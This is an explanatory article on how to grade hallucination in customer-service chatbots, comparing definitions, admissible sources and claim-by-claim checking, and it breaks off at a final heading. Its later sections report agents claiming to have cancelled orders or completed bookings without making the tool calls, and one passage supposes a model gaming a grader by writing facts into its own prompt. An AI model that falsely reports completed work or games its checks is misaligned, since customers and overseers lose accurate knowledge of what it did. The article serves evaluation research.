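# Grading hallucination in customer-service chatbots: unsupported content and replies to unanswerable questions

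## What a support chatbot is given, and two meanings of hallucination

Shops, airlines and software firms use customer-service chatbots to answer questions about orders, refunds and accounts in ordinary written language. Many of these chatbots now run on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words before it. A language model can produce a fluent sentence whether or not anything supports it. Researchers call an unsupported sentence a hallucination, but they disagree about what counts as support.

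Grading a support chatbot means deciding which of its replies contain fabricated content. The grader may be a person or a judge model, a second language model that assesses the chatbot's replies. Either way, the verdict depends on what information the chatbot was given and which meaning of hallucination the grader applies.

### What goes into a reply

The company writes the model's instructions, called the system prompt, in advance. They set out the chatbot's job, its tone and the rules it must follow. The software puts these instructions and any earlier messages in the conversation before the customer's latest message, and the model writes its reply as a continuation of the whole text. *HalluDetect* (2025), which compares chatbots for consumer complaints in India, lists the inputs to a reply as the conversation history, the customer's latest query and the legal documents the system has retrieved.

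Retrieval is necessary because a company usually has far more documentation than it can sensibly paste into every prompt. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes two arrangements. In the simpler one, a search step that doesn't involve the language model selects passages and inserts them into the prompt. In the other, the model calls search functions as tools. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, report that LinkedIn's support chatbot has a search tool of this kind, and that the model decides when to search and how to word the query. The tool searches only the latest snapshot of help articles, learning content and product documentation, to keep outdated guidance out of replies.

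Tools also fetch the customer's own records. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests models in a simulated online shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The model receives the shop's policy document and a list of tools, but it cannot see the database directly. A tool call can return an order record, such as one listing a blue stainless steel water bottle at $54.04. Other tools change the records, for example by modifying a booking or processing a refund (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). If the model never looks up the order, it doesn't have the price, but nothing in its design prevents it from writing one.

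The remaining source of information is what the model retains from training, which researchers call parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's numerical parameters. It includes a lot about how shops generally behave, such as that they tend to have phone lines, replace broken goods and offer vouchers as an apology. A grader can read the prompt, the retrieved articles and the order record, but has no equivalent text to check for parametric knowledge. A sentence that comes from it also looks like any other sentence in the reply.

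Companies try to stop chatbots from using parametric knowledge by instructing them not to. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025), which covers another Indian consumer chatbot, describes a prompt telling the model to admit ignorance when a question falls outside its document collection, but still lists hallucination as a major concern. Wang and colleagues report more success. They ran several versions of LinkedIn's chatbot repeatedly on 100 past support interactions and counted a reply as hallucinated if it contained any factual claim that the retrieved articles could not account for. Three simpler retrieval set-ups hallucinated in 4.8 to 6.2 per cent of replies, while the full system, which has explicit constraints against relying on parametric knowledge, did so in less than 0.1 per cent. It is plausible that the full system hallucinated less, but the judge's assessments matched human labels 87 per cent of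 the time, which is not accurate enough to support so precise a figure.

### The kettle shop

Consider a fictional online shop that sells kettles. Its chatbot has no search tool and no access to order records, so the prompt makes up the whole of its supplied context, meaning everything the chatbot is allowed to answer from. The prompt contains three pieces of information for customers:

- Returns are accepted within 30 days with a receipt.
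- Delivery takes 3 to 5 working days.
- Help is available at help@example.com on weekdays.

It gives no phone number, and it contains nothing about damaged goods or compensation.

One customer asks, "What number can I ring?" Another asks, "My kettle arrived cracked, what will you do?" Both questions are unanswerable, meaning that the supplied context does not contain the answer. It does contain the email address, which is useful to both customers. The returns rule may also help the customer with the cracked kettle, although it leaves open whether the shop would offer a replacement, a repair or anything else. The model's training makes a fuller reply more likely, because real shops' web pages often contain phone numbers and promises of replacements.

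### False in the world, or unsupported

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, note that "hallucinating", applied to language models, can mean producing text that is nonfactual or text that is unfaithful to the input. If a passage states that water has a smell and the model writes that water is odourless, the model's sentence is true, but it is a hallucination in the second sense because it is unfaithful to the passage. Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, make the same distinction and call the two types factual and faithfulness hallucination.

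For a support chatbot, the distinction applies to each claim, meaning each statement in a reply that a grader could check. A factual error is a claim that is false, regardless of what the supplied context contains. An unsupported claim is one that the supplied context neither states nor implies, even if it is true.

Truth and support vary independently, which gives four cases. Examples of all four require some facts about the kettle shop that aren't in its prompt. Suppose the shop honours its returns rule. Its courier is overloaded, so parcels now take nine working days, and nobody has updated the prompt. The shop has a phone line on 01632 960017. It gives refunds for cracked kettles, never replacements.

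| Case | Claim in the reply | Factual error? | Unsupported claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | "You can return a kettle within 30 days with a receipt." | No | No |
| Supported and false | "Delivery takes 3 to 5 working days." | Yes | No |
| Unsupported and true | "You can ring us on 01632 960017." | No | Yes |
| Unsupported and false | "We replace cracked kettles free of charge." | Yes | Yes |

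Under either meaning, the returns claim passes and the replacement promise fails, but the verdicts differ on the delivery time and the phone number. A grader looking for factual errors fails the delivery time, even though the chatbot repeated its instructions correctly and whoever maintains the prompt is at fault. If the grader is looking for unsupported claims instead, the phone number fails, even though it works. The strict rule treats every unsupported claim as fabrication, including the phone number. Whether that rule is right for a support chatbot is a separate question.

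The two verdicts also need different evidence. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *HalluLens* that judging factuality requires an outside source of truth. A grader has to find out how long parcels really take before failing the delivery claim, but only has to read the prompt to fail the phone number. Bang and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for inconsistency with the input or the training data. In one of their examples, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a user asks where the games took place according to the document. They class the model's answer, "Paris", as factual but hallucinated because it contradicts the document.

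The choice of definition made a large difference in Bao and colleagues' study of ten models' summaries of short passages. Their annotators separated out "benign" hallucinations, which the passage does not support but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning does, so that a reader would accept or even welcome them. When only unwanted hallucinations counted, 49 per cent of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, contained at least one, and the model ranked fourth of ten. When benign and borderline cases also counted, the share rose to 84 per cent for the same summaries, and the model fell to joint seventh. The researchers had picked passages on which automatic detectors disagreed, so neither percentage describes everyday use.

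Some datasets let users count hallucinations under either meaning. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark hallucinated passages in nearly 18,000 replies that models wrote from supplied material. If a reply says that a restaurant takes credit cards and the material doesn't support this, the statement counts as a hallucination even if it may be true. The annotators gave such passages an extra tag so that users with a more lenient standard can exclude them.

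Other graders mix the two meanings. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) includes a judge prompt with three types of hallucination. One covers fabricated, unsupported content, but only where the retrieved results contain something clearly relevant to the request. Another covers replies that contradict objective facts or real business information, and the last covers replies that stray from the customer's request. Read literally, this prompt would not flag the kettle shop's phone number, because the supplied context has nothing relevant to phone calls, the number contradicts no fact, and the customer asked for it. A wrong number should fail as a contradiction of business information if the judge has some way to check it.

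### Contradicting a source and adding to it

An older distinction comes from research on automatic summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, called a hallucination intrinsic when it misrepresents material in the document and extrinsic when it adds material that a reader could not infer from it. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, sharpened the definitions, so that an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. In one of their examples, which is close to customer service, a dialogue system receives a record with the name Pickwick Hotel and a moderate price range. A reply that the hotel is expensive contradicts the record, while a reply that it is in San Diego adds a claim that cannot be checked against the record.

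At the kettle shop, "You have 60 days to return it" contradicts the prompt, while the phone number and the replacement promise add to it. All three claims are unsupported. An unsupported claim can still be true, since the shop might have extended its returns period to 60 days last week without changing the prompt.

Additions seem to be the more common fault. In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) asked human judges to read 1,500 replies from a dialogue system built on GPT-2, an early language model, which had been given a set of facts to talk about. Between 18 and 28 per cent of replies added unsupported material without misusing the supplied facts, and between 2 and 7 per cent misused the facts without adding anything, depending on how the system chose its words. Niu and colleagues found the same order in models from 2023, with additions especially dominant when the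 task was answering questions. Those models and their error rates are long out of date. But one would expect the same pattern at the kettle shop, where the difficult questions are about things the prompt doesn't cover, so there is little for a reply to contradict.

Whether additions are a fault has been disputed from the start. Maynez and colleagues would accept them in summaries if they were true and improved the summary. In their study, 77 per cent of the one-sentence summaries written by journalists contained material that the article did not support, about the same share as for the mach
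-written summaries. The researchers presumed that the journalists' additions were true, whereas more than 90 per cent of the hallucinations from the best of the four systems were wrong. A journalist writing about a mayoral election knows what year it is, but a chatbot that produces a phone number for a small kettle shop may have no comparable knowledge to draw on.

The terms intrinsic and extrinsic have since become unreliable. Bang and colleagues redefined extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data and widened intrinsic hallucination to include content the input does not support. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) follows their definitions and classes all RAGTruth annotations as intrinsic, including those for added content. An invented phone number is therefore extrinsic in a paper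 from 2022 but intrinsic in one from 2026. Plain labels are easier to use consistently across papers, such as those in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), where annotators mark each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted or not mentioned, with a further label for remarks irrelevant to the question.

The most general definition available also has difficulty with claims that the source does not mention. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every definition presupposes a reference world that fixes what is true, a view that determines how much of that world is available to the model, and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. Together, these determine whether each claim in a reply is true, false or unknown. A reply is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false, but an unknown claim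 alone does not make it one.

Under this definition, if the reference is the prompt, the kettle shop chatbot's 60-day returns period is false, and the phone number and replacement promise are both unknown. If the reference is the facts about the shop, the phone number is true and the promise is false. The strict rule is harsher with either reference, because it fails unknown claims as well as false ones. Liu and colleagues let the people who build an application choose the reference, but ask them to declare whether it is an internal database, the retrieved documents or the live state of a system.

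## Deciding what the chatbot may rely on

The strict rule has a single condition: a reply fails if it contains even one unsupported claim, however good the rest of it is.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write this condition in symbols and compare it with its main rival, which looks for factual errors. They studied answers to general-knowledge questions, where a short list of reference answers took the place of a company's documents. Adapted to a support chatbot, with C for the supplied context and c for a claim in the reply, the two rules are:

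- Strict rule: the reply fails if C ⊭ c for at least one claim, meaning that the context does not provide enough evidence for it.
- Factual rule: the reply fails if C ⊨ ¬c for at least one claim, meaning that the context contradicts it, or if a specific claim such as a name, date or number is false.

The two rules give different verdicts on the kettle shop's phone number and its out-of-date delivery time. But neither formula defines C, so a grader can reverse the verdict on a reply by adding a source to C or removing one.

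### Which sources can support a claim

Published graders agree that a claim can rest on material the chatbot looked up for the reply, but they disagree about most other sources. Wang and colleagues accept only the support articles that LinkedIn's chatbot retrieved. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge model for a chatbot at the company T-Tech, which answers customers' questions about a bank's bonuses for referring friends. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) grades voice agents on simulated calls, for example to an airline. *TEA-Bench* (2026) includes a checker for emotional-support chatbots, and *Hallucination Evaluation* documents one that the software firm Unique builds into its AI platform.

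In the table, "no" means that the published rule does not list the source as support.

| Grader | Instructions | Customer's statements | Chatbot's earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Stoianov and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Bogavelli and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| *TEA-Bench* | No | Yes | No |
| Unique | No | Yes | Yes |

Graders usually have to count the chatbot's instructions as a source it may rely on. The kettle shop's chatbot retrieves nothing, so a grader who applied LinkedIn's definition literally would mark even the 30-day returns period as unsupported. Excluding instructions makes more sense where the prompt gives rules of conduct and the facts are in the articles. When instructions do count, a grader should read them narrowly. For example, an instruction to reassure customers that the shop will put things right does not imply that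 it will replace a kettle.

Counting the instructions as evidence also means that whoever edits the prompt can make any claim count as supported. This matters most when the editor is a program. In one experiment, Stoianov and colleagues had a language model write 50 candidate versions of their chatbot's instructions and tool descriptions to find one that scored higher. They did not treat the rewritten text as factual evidence. If they had, the model could presumably have raised the score by writing convenient facts into the prompt.

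When a chatbot has documents, the grader has to decide whether it may rely on the whole collection or only on the passages it retrieved. Suppose the kettle shop adds 40 help articles, one of which contains its phone number, and the chatbot gives the correct number without searching. The reply passes if the whole collection counts and fails if only retrieved passages do. LinkedIn and T-Tech both use retrieved passages. That is the better choice for the strict rule, because a number the model gives without searching will stay the same after the shop edits the article. Also checking the claim against the whole collection is useful, because it shows whether the search missed something the shop had documented.

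Results from other tools, such as order records, have to count as support too, or the chatbot could never report the status of an order. An empty result supports very little. If a search for an order finds nothing, the chatbot can say that it couldn't find the order, but not that the customer never placed one. Some supported statements are also ones the chatbot isn't allowed to make. At T-Tech, a tool can return the bonus owed to someone who invited a friend while the chatbot is talking to that friend. A reply that reveals the amount would pass the strict rule but break the company's disclosure rules, so the grader needs to check disclosure separately.

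Customers supply facts that nobody else has. When someone writes that their kettle arrived cracked, the reply "I'm sorry your kettle arrived cracked" contains a claim that appears nowhere in the prompt. Bogavelli and colleagues accept what the caller has said as a source, and their airline agent needs the caller's confirmation number to find a booking. In contrast, the judge used by Stoianov and colleagues relies on the conversation to understand the request, but not as evidence for the answer.

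Suppose a customer writes, "Your colleague promised me a free replacement," and the chatbot replies, "Yes, we'll send you a free replacement." If everything the customer writes counts as support, this reply passes even if the shop's policy doesn't allow free replacements. A reasonable compromise is to accept customers' statements as evidence about their own situation, but not about the shop's rules, prices or promises.

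The chatbot's earlier replies should not count as evidence about the shop. If the chatbot invents a phone number in its first reply and repeats it in its third, the repetition does not support the number. Unique's judge prompt accepts the conversation between the user and the agent as support, so the repeated number could be graded as supported. The transcript can still support claims about the conversation itself, such as "I gave you our email address earlier."

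Common knowledge is harder to exclude, because nobody can read the prompt without it. A grader has to know that Tuesday is a weekday before accepting "You can get help by email on Tuesday." The strict rule can allow knowledge of words, calendars and arithmetic, which only helps interpret the prompt, while excluding knowledge of what shops usually do. "Most kettles come with a one-year guarantee" adds information to the prompt, and it relies on the same general assumptions about shops that lead a model to invent policies.

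Other graders are more lenient. The judge prompt in *EVA-Bench* exempts courtesies, general domain knowledge and hedged common-sense caveats. The checker in *TEA-Bench* ignores purely emotional support and generic coping suggestions. Exemptions like these would let the kettle shop's chatbot give sensible advice that its prompt doesn't contain, such as a warning not to switch on a cracked kettle. But the judge would also have to decide whether "Shops usually replace faulty goods" is general domain knowledge. The shop can avoid that problem by putting the safety warning in the prompt, so that the chatbot can give it without an exemption.

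Since the strict rule accepts what the context implies, graders also need limits on inference. At the kettle shop, the returns rule implies that a customer who bought a kettle 20 days ago and still has the receipt can return it. If a customer ordered a kettle 32 days ago and received it 28 days ago, graders can't infer whether the customer can return it, because the prompt doesn't specify when the 30 days begin. "Returns are accepted" does not imply that the customer will get their money back, although many readers would assume so without noticing. The absence of a phone number does not imply "We have no phone line," and this shop does have one.

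Stoianov and colleagues give a constructed example of an unsupported claim that is easy to miss. A chatbot retrieves a rule that a customer's status updates within 96 hours of completing the requirements, then tells the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours. The rule gives that time limit only for the status update. A grader can test for this kind of error by pointing to the supporting sentences and naming each step from them to the claim. If a step needs a fact about the company that no supplied sentence contains, the claim is unsupported.

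Some companies also require a fixed line in every reply. *HalluDetect* describes a grader that fails any phone number missing from the context, except the national consumer helpline, which the chatbot must mention every time. This exemption would still apply if the number changed, so the grader could pass an outdated one. If the required line is in the chatbot's instructions and the grader accepts those instructions as support, the line passes without an exemption.

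### What the competing definitions count

After deciding what belongs in the supplied context, a grader still has to decide which faults to call hallucinations. LinkedIn's definition is close to the strict rule with a very small supplied context. In the tests on 100 past interactions, the full system hallucinated in less than 0.1 per cent of replies, compared with 4.8 to 6.2 per cent for the three simpler designs.

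The full system does not seem to have achieved this by saying less. The judge model rated 87.8 per cent of its replies as addressing every part of the customer's question, against 75.0 to 79.0 per cent for the simpler designs. But the sample is too small to support the lowest hallucination rate. Even if a grader found no hallucinations, it would take about 3,000 independent replies to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below 0.1 per cent, and repeated runs on the same 100 interactions are not independent.

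*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* introduces OlaBench, a ByteDance benchmark that defines hallucination much more broadly. It lists four types, three of which came up earlier: misuse of retrieved results, contradiction of objective or business facts, and irrelevance. The fourth covers replies that seem coherent but conflict with how the business works, for example by giving the steps of a procedure in the wrong order.

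OlaBench counts some replies as hallucinations that the strict rule would pass. If a customer asks the kettle shop for a phone number and the chatbot answers only that returns are accepted within 30 days, OlaBench would count the reply as a hallucination because it doesn't address the request, even though the chatbot fabricated nothing. The benchmark also counts outdated information, so the reply giving the kettle shop's old delivery time would fail. Both replies deserve criticism, but a company that sees only the combined rate can't tell whether its chatbot is inventing things, failing to address requests or repeating an old document.

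On OlaBench's hallucination test, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 16.5 per cent of replies and Gemini 3 Pro in 20.1 per cent, though newer models have since superseded both. ByteDance's experts drew the test's 1,000 dialogues from past sessions with potential safety problems, so these rates are likely to be higher than in ordinary use. A model ByteDance trained hallucinated in 19.7 per cent of replies on the test, but in fewer than 10 per cent when people checked its live conversations. The judge model's labels differed from human labels in more than one case in six, which makes the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro hard to interpret.

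The two studies used different questions, judges and definitions, so these figures don't show that LinkedIn's simpler designs, at around 5 per cent, were more reliable than GPT-5.2.

A third approach also checks for unsupported claims but tolerates small ones. Bogavelli and colleagues rate each conversation's faithfulness from 1 to 3. A conversation needs a 2 to pass, which allows for a minor embellishment that wouldn't affect any decision by the caller. Across 12 voice systems, 56.4 per cent of conversations passed. Requiring a 3 would have lowered the pass rate to 24.4 per cent, but the rating also covers broken policies and misreported tool results, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from unsupported claims.

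### The case for the strict rule

The strongest practical argument is that the grader needs no outside knowledge. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators could consult external sources because their questions concerned public facts, but the kettle shop's practice on cracked kettles may not be written down anywhere. Unique's prompt avoids this problem by having the judge ignore outside knowledge and check only whether the references or conversation support the output.

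OlaBench shows why the alternative is difficult. Its judge has to recognise when a reply contradicts real business information, but the only inputs named in its task are the service policy, the customer's question and the reply. ByteDance trained the judge on its own annotated conversations, so the judge may have learned many of the relevant facts from them. However, those facts go out of date, and the judge cannot detect when they do.

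A second argument is that the company controls most of the facts its chatbot needs. If the kettle shop wants the chatbot to give out its phone number, it can add the number to the prompt, and the same reply will then pass. For each failure, the shop can either stop the chatbot from making the claim or supply the missing information. Supplying the information is harder when the shop doesn't control the facts, such as customers' legal rights over faulty goods, because it has to get the law right and keep the prompt up to date.

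The strict rule also keeps luck from affecting the grades. Suppose one chatbot product serves a hundred small shops with prompts like the kettle shop's, and it produces a plausible phone number whenever a customer asks for one. For a few shops, the number happens to work. A grader looking for factual errors would pass those replies and fail the others, although the chatbot did the same thing every time. The strict rule gives all the replies the same verdict, so it measures the chatbot's tendency to guess, which is what the company needs to know about.

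This argument is weaker for a large company. A major airline's phone number may appear many times in a model's training data, so a chatbot that gives it correctly is probably reproducing it from that data. But the airline can change its number after the model is trained, and a reply with the old number looks just like a reply with the current one.

### True additions and well-informed humans

The most obvious objection to the strict rule is that it penalises correct and useful information. Valjakka and colleagues measured how often this happens with general-knowledge questions. Three small models each answered 300 questions, and a human annotator marked each of the 900 answers for factual correctness. Seven judge models then graded the same answers, first with a prompt similar to the strict rule and then with a prompt for finding factual errors.

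The human accepted 147 answers from the model Mistral-7B. The judge GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of them with the stricter prompt and 40 with the factual prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged only 28 with the stricter prompt, so judges differed in how literally they applied it. Additions to the core answer were a major cause of the wrong flags. When the researchers removed the elaborations from a set of answers in a separate check, the share of acceptable answers that the stricter prompt flagged fell from 52.9 to 23.2 per cent.

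These results show what goes wrong when a grader uses the strict rule to measure truth. They apply less to customer support because the study's reference answers were so short that almost any helpful detail went beyond them, whereas a company can make its documents as full as it likes. Valjakka and colleagues also note that support from the source is often the intended target when a system answers from retrieved documents. Still, harmless additions do occur in customer support. Stoianov and colleagues reviewed disagreements between their judge and human assessors and found 67 that concerned unsupported additions that were benign by the assessors' criteria.

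A more serious objection comes from the same team, which applied a version of the strict rule to people. In November 2026 they reported a check on replies that human operators had written to T-Tech's customers. An automated checker called Walker split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims, then compared each claim with the chatbot's knowledge base and the recorded results of its tools. These sources fully supported 74.8 per cent of the claims. Only 54.8 per cent of the replies had full support for every claim and a reason in the context for every question to the customer, so a strict grader would have failed a large share of the replies written by experienced staff.

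The main reason is that the operators could see records that the chatbot could not. Of the roughly 2,190 claims without full support, about 1,130 concerned missing, incomplete or ambiguous customer data, such as the state of an application or the deadline for a reward. About 580 involved general rules missing from the documents. The remaining 480 or so were about how the service operates, such as whether the bank can reconsider a decision. Manual review suggested that outright mistakes by operators affected at most about 5 per cent of the examples inspected.

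In a test on 100 examples, Walker's precision at finding gaps was 0.66, so about a third of the claims it flagged were false alarms. Its recall was 0.90, so it missed about a tenth of the real gaps. The researchers tuned it this way because they preferred false alarms to missed gaps. If the same error rates applied to the full set of claims, the true number of gaps would be about 1,600 instead of 2,190, and the chatbot's sources would support about 81 per cent of the operators' claims. This correction is rough because the test was small, but it doesn't change the main finding.

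A grader applying the strict rule should not use the same supplied context for human operators and chatbots when only the operators can see the customer's record. An operator who has the record open and writes that a bonus will arrive on Friday is reporting a fact, while a chatbot that writes the same sentence without access to the record is guessing. The strict rule should give them different verdicts, and it will if the grader includes the record in the operator's supplied context.

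A chatbot that obeys the strict rule can tell customers less than an operator could. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit at LinkedIn, where the chatbot cannot produce a correct answer if no authoritative article exists. The remedy is to supply more information. T-Tech's editors and developers used Walker's findings to add documents and extend the chatbot's tools, and the share of supported items rose from 60.0 per cent in a pilot to 75.9 per cent in the final run. The researchers also changed the checking instructions and used different samples of replies between runs, so the additions may not explain all of the rise. One addition was the rule about status updates within 96 hours, which operators had been telling customers about although it wasn't in the knowledge base. After the edit, the same sentence counted as a supported claim, although the bank's service hadn't changed.

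### When the supplied document is wrong

The strict rule has the opposite weakness of passing a reply that repeats an error in a document, such as the kettle shop's out-of-date delivery time. The customer receives false information, and a company that tracks only fabrication will not find out. Stoianov and colleagues list this among the limits of their checks, which show that the available sources support a claim but not that those sources are correct or complete.

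Bad source material can affect many replies at once. Wang and colleagues describe incidents at LinkedIn in which polluted content got into the search index, which took hours to rebuild. Engineers learned to cut the recovery time to minutes by redirecting searches to content they knew to be safe. Until they redirected searches, a reply that faithfully repeated the polluted content would have passed the strict rule.

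A company should therefore keep a separate record of factual errors in its documents and make somebody responsible for correcting them. This is much less work than checking the truth of every reply. For example, the kettle shop's prompt contains three pieces of information for customers. The owner could check them in a few minutes each week, while the chatbot might repeat them in hundreds of conversations.

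Sources can also conflict. If the shop later connects its chatbot to the courier's tracking system, the tracking record might show a delivery date nine working days away while the prompt still has the promised 3 to 5. A reply that repeats the prompt would then contradict the tracking record. The grader needs to know in advance which source takes priority. T-Tech keeps a map of its knowledge base that shows which document to use for each purpose and which takes precedence. For the kettle shop, a dated record for a particular parcel should override a general statement about delivery.

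A customer may be the first to notice that the delivery time in the prompt is wrong. If someone writes that their kettle has been in the post for eight working days, the chatbot can reply, "Delivery should take 3 to 5 working days, so your parcel is late." This follows from the prompt and the customer's account, so it passes the strict rule. If several customers report the same delay in one week, the owner should check the delivery time in the prompt.

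## Checking a reply claim by claim

Judge models grade badly when they give one verdict on a whole reply, although this is the quickest method once a grader has settled what the chatbot may rely on. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tested judge prompts on about 400 replies that models had written from a supplied document. When asked for a single verdict on each reply, GPT-4o passed 94 per cent of the replies that should have failed. When it had to label every sentence first, it passed 32 per cent of them, but it also wrongly failed 17 per cent of good replies, up from 1 per cent. The Anthropic and Google models in the test, also from 2024, changed in the same directions.

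The usual reason for checking each claim separately is that the correct text around an isolated error hides it (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*). The grader splits the reply into claims, sets aside any text that asserts nothing, looks for a passage that supports each claim, labels the claim, and combines the labels into a grade.

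### Splitting the reply

FActScore (2023) splits a text into short facts and reports the share that an outside source such as Wikipedia supports. SAFE, VeriScore and DnD followed in 2024 with different ways of splitting. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, which keeps the verifiable parts of each sentence, works out what any ambiguous words refer to, and then splits the sentence into claims.

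A splitter can go wrong by adding something to the reply or by leaving something out. On answers from Microsoft's Copilot, 99 per cent of the claims from both Claimify and VeriScore followed from the original text, compared with 89 per cent for DnD. But Claimify captured 88 per cent of the checkable details, and VeriScore only 56 per cent. Omissions are dangerous under the strict rule, because a grader can't fail a claim that the splitter has dropped. Claimify also discards a whole sentence if it can't resolve an ambiguity in it. A support grader should send such a sentence to a person instead, because a customer will still read "They'll replace it next week" as a promise even if it's unclear who "they" are.

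Splitting a reply into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that a sentence about California and New York banning plastic bags could eventually yield the claim "California exists". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared splitting methods across six test settings, and the average number of claims ranged from 1.66 to 22.92. FActScore produced the most claims but did not give the most accurate verdicts. The researchers' own splitter, trained partly by rewarding splits that led a separate checking model to the right answer, averaged 8.14 claims and gave the best results of the methods compared. For a support chatbot, it is sensible to stop splitting when no part of a claim could be wrong while the rest is right.

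The splitter should also keep the chatbot's wording. Oukelmoun and colleagues have theirs copy claims word for word so that it doesn't correct errors while restating them. But copied claims still contain words like "it" and "they", and even splitters that rewrite claims sometimes leave these in. In a manual check of 410 automatically extracted claims, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports one that misstated the original and 13 that couldn't be interpreted without the surrounding text. Claimify adds the missing information in square brackets, so a grader can tell the chatbot's words from the splitter's inferences.

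### Setting aside what asserts nothing

"Hello", "I'm sorry to hear that" and "Is there anything else I can help with?" contain no claims to check. Jacovi and colleagues include a label for such sentences, covering greetings, opinions, questions and disclaimers.

The grader should not exempt every question, because some questions presuppose facts that may be false. "Would you like your replacement in black or silver?" presupposes that the shop will send a replacement and that it stocks both colours. A customer who reads it will expect a new kettle. The grader should write out each presupposition as a claim and check it like any other. Offers need the same treatment. "Shall I ask the team to ring you?" presupposes that the chatbot can contact the team and that the team makes calls.

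The judge prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) has two further exemptions that a strict grader should limit. It exempts hedges, which is reasonable for the words "I think" but not for the claim that follows them. It also exempts most statements that something is absent, on the grounds that a document can't verify them. At the kettle shop, that exemption would leave "We have no phone line" unchecked.

### Finding a passage and choosing a label

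For each remaining claim, the grader looks for a passage that supports all of it and copies that passage into the record. One of the prompts that Jacovi and colleagues tested requires this, and allows outside knowledge only when it is trivial. The grader then chooses one of four labels:

- **Supported:** the supplied context states or implies the whole claim. "You need a receipt to return a kettle."
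- **Partly supported:** the context covers some of the claim. "Returns are free within 30 days with a receipt."
- **Contradicted:** the context rules the claim out. "You have 60 days to return it."
- **Not found:** the context doesn't settle the claim either way. "Our kettles have a two-year guarantee."

Some graders give partial credit. The judge prompt in *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of systems that answer questions about Canadian case law, awards one point out of two for partial support. Under the strict rule, a partly supported claim is better split again. The claims about the 30 days and the receipt then pass, and "returns are free" fails. The rubric for legal research tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) similarly counts a whole answer as ungrounded if a source supports only one of two propositions that matter to the question.

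Claims marked "contradicted" and "not found" both fail, but they need different repairs. A contradiction means the chatbot had the right information and misused it. If the grader found no support for a claim, the shop may be able to supply the missing information. The record should also identify the words at fault. *HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for conversations, required judge models to do this.

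### Errors that resemble supported claims

Suppose the kettle shop adds a line to its prompt: "We may refund return postage on faulty kettles." The reply "We will refund your return postage" shares most of its words with that line but promises a refund that the line only says is possible. To catch this, the splitter must preserve words such as "may", "usually" and "up to", and the grader must compare them with the source. A judge can miss even a reversal of meaning. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024), a study by Jing, Billa and Godbout at the travel company Expedia, describes a support conversation in which a customer learned that a pending card charge would be dropped automatically. GPT-4 gave full marks to a summary sentence stating that the charge would not be dropped automatically.

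A chatbot can also attach a correct fact to the wrong product. Suppose a shop's help articles give its glass kettle a two-year guarantee and don't mention one for the steel kettle. A customer asks about the steel kettle, and the chatbot replies, "It has a two-year guarantee." A grader that searches for those words alone will find the passage about the glass kettle and may pass the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson give a similar example. The claim "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence about Stephen Miller's role in US immigration policy, but a search could support it with an article about a John Miller who designs buildings. They test for this by adding the missing context and checking whether the verdict changes. With the context added, the kettle claim becomes "It [the steel kettle] has a two-year guarantee," which the help articles don't support.

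"I have cancelled your order" is a claim about what the chatbot has done, and only a tool record can support it. The grader needs to find a cancellation call for that order and a result showing it succeeded. A call that only looked up the order is not enough. As *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out, these records are already in the model's context, so the check needs no outside knowledge. The kettle shop's chatbot has no tools, so "I've passed your details to our team" is unsupported in every conversation.

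*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some models claimed to have sent messages or completed bookings without making the necessary tool calls. In one test, a model created real calendar events from reservation details that no tool had returned.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often models report success after failing, using 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to the simulated shop of Yao and colleagues. The models failed 1,730 of the tasks and claimed success in their closing message in 616 of those, or 36 per cent of failures and about 6 per cent of all conversations. They claimed success in 45 per cent of failed airline tasks and 47 per cent of failed retail tasks, but in only 3 per cent of failed telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result.

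Advani identified these cases by searching the closing messages of failed conversations for phrases such as "has been cancelled". The 616 cases could therefore include some in which the model did cancel the order but got another part of the task wrong. Judge models were also poor at telling false reports of success from true ones, because they treated confident wording as evidence. A grader should check the tool record before reading the chatbot's account.

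### When people disagree about support

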